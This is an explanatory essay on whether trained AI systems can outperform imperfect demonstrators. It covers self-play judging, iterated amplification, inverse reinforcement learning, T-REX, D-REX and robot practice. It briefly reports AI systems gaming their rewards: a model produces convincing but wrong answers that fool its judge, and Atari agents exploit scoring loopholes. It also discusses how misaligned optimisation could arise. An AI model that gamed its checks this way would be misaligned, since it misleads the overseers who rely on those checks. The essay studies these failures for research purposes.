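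Without a reliable check, the same kind of training can go wrong quickly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examined self-play in which a language model judged answers without an answer key. After one round of training, the number of wrong answers had barely changed, but the original judge accepted far more of them. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 89% for the smallest of three models, from 44% to 93% for the middle one, and from 60% to 89% for the largest. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and cleanly structured, but contained incorrect arithmetic.

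Using a different judge would not have been enough. When judges from three model families marked the smallest model's answers, all three newly accepted 255 of them after training. In 117 of those cases, none of the judges had accepted an answer before training.

### When nothing keeps score

Christian asks what could replace the score in an area like ethics, where no rules determine who won. People can give their opinions, but training on those opinions brings back the imitation ceiling, and training to win their approval encourages answers that are convincing but not necessarily right.

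Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose iterated amplification for tasks that are too large for one person to do or judge, such as setting economic policy. A person splits a question into smaller ones, asks them one at a time to copies of the model, and combines the answers into a reply. The model then learns to predict that reply from the original question alone. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate the splitting and combining, and produces most of the training data.

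Iterated amplification follows AlphaGo Zero's cycle with a team in place of the search, but it has no game result to correct it. The only standard for a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines answers.

One of the paper's five toy tasks shows how the model can improve. There are 64 boxes, each containing a slip with the number of a box, and the task is to find where someone ends up after starting at a given box and following, say, 40 slips. The splitter asks the model where the first 20 slips lead, then where 20 more lead from there. At first the model's answers are random, but the splitter can look up single slips, so it can follow two or three without help. Once the model has learned those answers, the team can follow four to seven slips, then up to 15, and eventually up to 63.

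The other tasks were to work out variables defined in terms of earlier ones, find the shortest route through a network, find the label attached to a group of connected points, and add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern. The model learned all five almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question.

Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification used the splitter only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task. The model still trained on many more answers than that, but the system generated them, and only the splitter's work would take a person's time.

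The main limitation is that a hand-coded algorithm, rather than a person, split up the questions and combined the answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Progress was also easy to measure because a program could compute the correct answers, which isn't possible in ethics. Finally, Christiano and colleagues chose training questions that covered all the smaller questions the algorithm would produce. On a real task, the designer would have to work out which questions to include.

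### Can hard questions be split, and do the errors build up?

Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task among copies of a model only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can learn from their combined work. They give the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. Copies of the model could estimate the cost of each, predict how many people would use it and look for risks, and a person could weigh up the results. Human organisations often outperform individuals by dividing work like this, despite internal politics that copies of a model would not have.

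Yudkowsky doubts that amplification works for ideas that take a long time to understand. Suppose each member of the team works for one day, which is long enough to get from arithmetic to basic algebra. He asks how such a team could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that nobody can grasp without calculus. The members could pass symbols along by rule, but then the understanding would be in the rules, and someone would have had to supply those rules. Christiano sees this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and wants to settle it by experiment. The toy tasks can't settle it, because their designers chose problems they already knew how to split.

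Errors can also compound. Suppose a model answers 99% of the simplest questions correctly, and each harder question depends on two answers from the level below. Five levels up, an answer depends on 2⁵ = 32 simple ones. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, that answer is right with probability 0.99³², or about 72%.

The experiments showed a small loss of accuracy at each step. The team was slightly less accurate than the model had been on the easier questions the team relied on, and the model was less accurate than the team it was copying. The model still learned the tasks. Retraining may have helped, since a network that finds the general rule can smooth over random mistakes in its examples. The hand-coded splitters also caught some errors. In the route-finding task, for instance, the splitter checked that a proposed first step was next to the starting point, and it returned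 a question mark when the answers didn't fit together. Ethical questions allow few such checks, and retraining would not remove a mistake that the team makes every time.

### A team of well-meaning parts

Even a capable team might not pursue its members' goals. Yudkowsky objects that a person's good intentions can only guide what the person understands. He compares the team to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following rules. That person can't order the food he likes, because he doesn't know which symbols name it. Similarly, a large team whose members are all kind might carry out a harmful plan if none of them can see it.

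Christiano replies that he isn't assuming that good parts make a good whole. He thinks a system becomes misaligned, pursuing goals its makers don't want, because of particular optimisation pressures within it. He aims to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such pressures, and repeat. He agrees that well-meaning agents could still together carry out a harmful search for solutions, and that the method would then have failed.

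This answers the charge of a simple logical mistake, but the hardest part remains, which is recognising a dangerous pressure in a system more capable than any of its members. Christiano hopes to use a stronger overseer that can examine how a weaker model reached its decision, and methods for finding situations where a model is likely to behave badly. He calls both problems hard, but he needs to solve them because, as in "Against mimicry", he doesn't rely on exact copies of people.

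Yudkowsky points out another difference from AlphaGo. More search improves a Go program because the game's result defines what counts as better play. Without an outside score, a system that keeps thinking can only rely on its own judgment of whether it has improved. Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he expects that people given that time would eventually reach good enough answers. The ceiling is then what the person would conclude after very long thought, rather than what they would say today.

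Under this arrangement, the person's haste, forgetfulness and ignorance of facts should matter less, because copies of the model can spend time on each part of a question. But a flaw in how the person splits questions and combines answers will survive. If a planner comparing transit systems never asks how people get home from night shifts, no copy will look into it, however many copies there are, and the model that imitates the planner will learn to leave it out too.

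The planner could ask the team what the comparison has overlooked, and a copy might mention night workers. But the planner would still decide how much weight to give them. If that weight is too low, the model learns it and applies it to questions the planner could never have answered alone.

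## Inferring the goal behind flawed demonstrations

A learner can try to work out what a demonstrator wants, rather than copy what they do, and then find a better way to get it. For example, a transit planner who forgets night-shift workers probably still wants everyone to get home. Small children can do this even when they have seen only a failed attempt. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christian described how children of about 18 months who see an adult reaching for a clothes peg that is too far away will walk over and hand it to them.

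Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from observed behaviour which reward function the demonstrator was pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to collect that reward. Christiano's block-stacking robot, for example, would stack slowly if it inferred that the person wanted a standing pile. Christian is optimistic because he thinks goals are often simpler than actions. A driver meets a huge number of traffic situations, but mostly wants to avoid hitting things, keep moving and obey a few rules.

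### The Stanford helicopter

A Stanford team used this idea to teach a radio-controlled helicopter aerobatics. They first tried to specify the flight path in code, but New Atlas reported that this worked for simple flips and rolls and not for complex stunts. They then recorded expert pilots. Even experts rarely fly a perfect stunt, but Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) pointed out that repeated demonstrations often go wrong in different ways, so together they can reveal the path the pilot intended.

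Suppose a pilot is 2 metres too far left at the top of a loop on one flight, and 1 metre too far right on each of the next two. The average position is exactly where the pilot wanted to be. Besides averaging, the real program lined up the flights and, according to *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, took account of the helicopter's dynamics and of prior knowledge. It then learned to control the helicopter along the path it had inferred.

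*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) reports that a helicopter flew the first autonomous loops and a complete airshow, and that it outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in all cases. Christian counts this as inverse reinforcement learning, although the program inferred a target path rather than a general rule for scoring flights.

The method depends on the pilot's errors varying between flights. If the pilot had drifted a metre to the left on every flight, the recordings would have matched, and only prior knowledge could have shown that the drift was a mistake.

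### Why the usual method stays under the ceiling

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods do not outperform the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, explain that the usual methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations appear near-optimal. If a nervous driver goes only 50 km/h on an empty motorway, a reward function that gives points for driving at 50 km/h fits the behaviour very well, and a program trained on that reward will drive too slowly as well.

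Many methods do allow for some mistakes. They commonly assume that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. In the earlier chess position, the good move is nine times as common as the blunder, so its inferred value is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A program that always picks the most valuable move will then never make that blunder. But like a low temperature setting, this assumption makes habitual mistakes worse.

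### Behaviour can't show which part is the flaw

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns R into behaviour, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Many combinations of p and R produce the same policy, so watching the demonstrator for longer would not reveal which combination is the right one.

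Suppose someone always takes the left path at a fork. At least three kinds of agent would do this:

| Agent | Reward for left | Reward for right | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards are |

A helper who wants to give this person what they value should send them left if they are rational and right if they are perverse, and needn't do anything if they are indifferent. Watching them at more forks doesn't help, because we can extend each description to fit whatever they do there. The ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Whatever policy the observer then follows, it is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

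Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out any of the three agents. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any explanation of the person has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and a program that does this needs only a few more lines to describe any of the three agents, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function also turns any sensible explanation into a perverse one of almost the same length.

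A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer but do not prove it, and their other results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. Humans must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that the program has to interpret, and they can change with the order of the questions.

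Inverse reinforcement learning can still work given a suitable assumption about the demonstrator's errors. For the helicopter program, the assumption was that the pilot's errors scatter around the intended path. A suitable assumption is much harder to find for everyday life.

Christian knows someone with an alcohol addiction who noticed that Instagram, or a similar app, had recorded that they stared whenever alcohol appeared on screen. Such apps record how many milliseconds an image stays in view, but a long look can be a lapse rather than a wish. A feed that treats it as a wish will show more alcohol to someone who may be trying to quit.

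The same person might pour away all the alcohol in the house, which would be good evidence that they don't want to be tempted. Christian thinks there are no good formal models yet of how people shape the situations they will face. Wiblin mentioned a suggestion from Christian's book to let people inspect the values a system has attributed to them and correct any mistakes. A company can also decide that some actions are more revealing than others. Christian described how Twitter could treat uninstalling the app as a definite sign of dissatisfaction, and then learn which patterns of use tend to come before an uninstall.

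### T-REX: ranking the demonstrations

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method by Brown, Goo and colleagues, learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The function only has to give better demonstrations a higher total reward than worse ones. It doesn't have to treat any of them as good, so the method can be used even when they are all poor.

A neural network gives each situation a reward, and adding these up over a whole run gives the run's predicted return, J. If run j ranks above run i, the network's probability for the correct order is

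P = exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)),

and the loss for that pair is −log P. Suppose the predicted returns are 2 for the worse run and 4 for the better one. Then P = e⁴ / (e² + e⁴), or about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Reversing the sign of every reward would lower P to 0.12 and raise the loss to 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere would give P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The ranking therefore counts against both the perverse and the indifferent explanations, as long as one trusts whoever did the ranking.

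Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that has to learn from screen images. T-REX therefore trains on short clips. For most of the Atari games, it used 6,000 pairs of clips, with each clip 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the clip from the better run as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor player can have a good few seconds. The clip from the better run never started earlier in the game than the other clip, so the network never had to rate the opening of a good game above the later stages of a bad one. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen.

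A reinforcement learning agent then played for 50 million frames to maximize the learned reward. It could surpass the demonstrations because the network can score situations that no demonstration reached. In *Space Invaders*, the screen with the highest learned reward that Brown and colleagues found showed every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations.

### Results on Atari games

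Brown and colleagues believed T-REX (2019) was the first method to do significantly better than a demonstrator without using the true rewards or asking people for feedback during training. For each game, they ranked 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents by their true scores. The T-REX and cloning figures below are averages over 30 games, from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning |
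|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while the clone did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. But some of the wins are less impressive than they look. In *Pong*, the network learned to reward long games that neither side clearly won. In *Q\*bert*, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly for good play. The agent still scored 32,346 points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that was not in the demonstrations, so its high score is weak evidence that the network had learned the goal. T-REX scored nothing in *Hero*, where the player has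 to find a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives.

An inherited flaw also survived in a test with a simulated running robot, which crawled in the worst set of demonstrations. T-REX learned to crawl much faster, covering a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of those demonstrations and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. It had inferred from the ranking that going further was better, but it kept the demonstrators' poor way of moving.

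### The ranker's mistakes

People can often rank attempts at a task much more easily than they can do the task themselves. Christian described a 2017 experiment in which a person watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took an hour, the robot could do backflips that most people could neither perform nor program. Christian was less confident about harder judgements, such as which of two imaginary newspaper front pages from 2030 shows a happier world.

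T-REX also works with some human demonstrations. Brown and colleagues ranked novice players' games by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in *Q\*bert*, *Space Invaders* and *Video Pinball*, where it scored about 20,000 against the novice's 4,210. It failed in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, which, like *Hero*, require finding a way through a maze.

In another test, crowd workers watched pairs of the earlier demonstrations from partly trained agents and chose the better one in each pair. Six workers judged each pair, and T-REX used the most common answer. These answers were 63–88% accurate in seven games and 59% in *Enduro*. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In *Enduro*, its score fell from 587 to almost zero.

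Accuracy alone doesn't explain these results. The workers were only 63% accurate on *Beam Rider*, yet T-REX scored slightly higher there than with perfect rankings. The kind of mistake probably matters too. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX coped with random errors in up to about 15% of pairs. But shared mistakes do not cancel out the way random ones can. If every worker thought long rallies showed skill at *Pong*, the network would learn to reward long rallies, and further training would only produce more of them.

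Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot demonstrations without a judge, using the order in which a learning agent had produced them and assuming that later attempts were better. In most cases, the results were similar to those with true rankings. The assumption would fail for a demonstrator who was getting tired or picking up bad habits.

With T-REX, the learner is therefore limited by what the ranker can recognise rather than by what the demonstrator can do. A novice who can't play well is useful if they can tell good play from bad. But a ranker who prefers the wrong thing can do more damage than a clumsy demonstrator, because reinforcement learning will optimise for the wrong thing much further than any demonstration did.

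### D-REX: making a ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that doesn't need a ranker. D-REX clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone worse on purpose. For Atari games, the clone took random actions 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and played 20 games at each level. D-REX ranks games with fewer random actions above those with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

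Whatever becomes rarer as noise increases is probably something the demonstrator wanted, and whatever becomes more common is probably something to avoid. Anything equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. The new information comes from assuming that the demonstrator plays better than chance and that more noise makes play worse.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though in *Q\*bert* it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In *Pong* it scored −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14 and the clone averaged 8.6. Because better players often survive longer, Brown, Goo and Niekum also checked whether D-REX had merely learned to reward staying alive, by training another agent that received one point for every time step. D-REX did better than this agent in every game except *Pong*.

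Noise can't expose a consistent bad habit. If a driver always brakes too late, late braking is most common in the runs with the least noise, so D-REX will tend to treat it as part of the goal.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also proved a condition under which a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. Let G be the gap between the demonstrator's expected return and the best possible one, and let e be the largest error in the learned reward for any situation. The learner is certain to do better if

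G > d + 2e / (1 − γ),

where d measures how far the learner's behaviour differs from the best behaviour, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 100. If e is 0.01, the last term is 2, but if e is 0.1, it is 20. It is thus easier to guarantee an improvement on a poor demonstrator than on a good one, and small errors in the reward add up over a long task.

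Errors in the learned reward function are likely to be largest in unfamiliar situations. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that T-REX and D-REX both stop updating the reward function before reinforcement learning starts, and that the agent may then reach situations that are not in the demonstrations. This resembles compounding error, except that the agent may go to these situations because the faulty reward is high there. The paper also questions whether more noise always makes play worse in complex tasks.

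### Robots that practise

Recent work on robots avoids some of these problems by having people judge new attempts as the robot makes them. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that starts with human demonstrations and then practises tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.

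The robot loses one point for every time step and many points for failing, so fast successes score best. A second network predicts how many steps remain. Suppose it predicts 50 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 30. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten, so its actions were 10 steps better than expected. The model trains on both good and bad actions, each with a label showing whether it beat a threshold. When the model runs the robot, its instructions include the "positive" label. Human corrections are always labeled positive.

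Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and the harder laundry, and roughly halved the failures. It also worked without human corrections in a test where the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised its success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues compared the robot with earlier versions of the model, not with its human operators, so the results show that it improved on its training from demonstrations, but not that it outperformed the people who gave them.

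*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares its robots with people. The robots learned five tasks from human demonstrations and corrections, then improved by copying their own successful attempts. During that second stage, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt pass or fail. When a robot failed, the program found moments in successful attempts that resembled the few seconds before the failure, and trained more heavily on them. With 96 robots, success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

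Marking which attempts succeeded was not enough by itself. In a test with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7%, but copying successful attempts without matching them to failures reached only 64.2%, worse than before the practice began.

Across the five tasks, the robots succeeded 93.3–99.2% of the time, while six people operating them remotely averaged 71.7–90.8%. But in three of the tasks, at least one operator succeeded in all 20 attempts. Remote control is also a handicap, since people who are good at a task may struggle to guide a robot through it, as Brown, Goo and Niekum note. Someone packing the box by hand would be harder to beat than the average remote operator.
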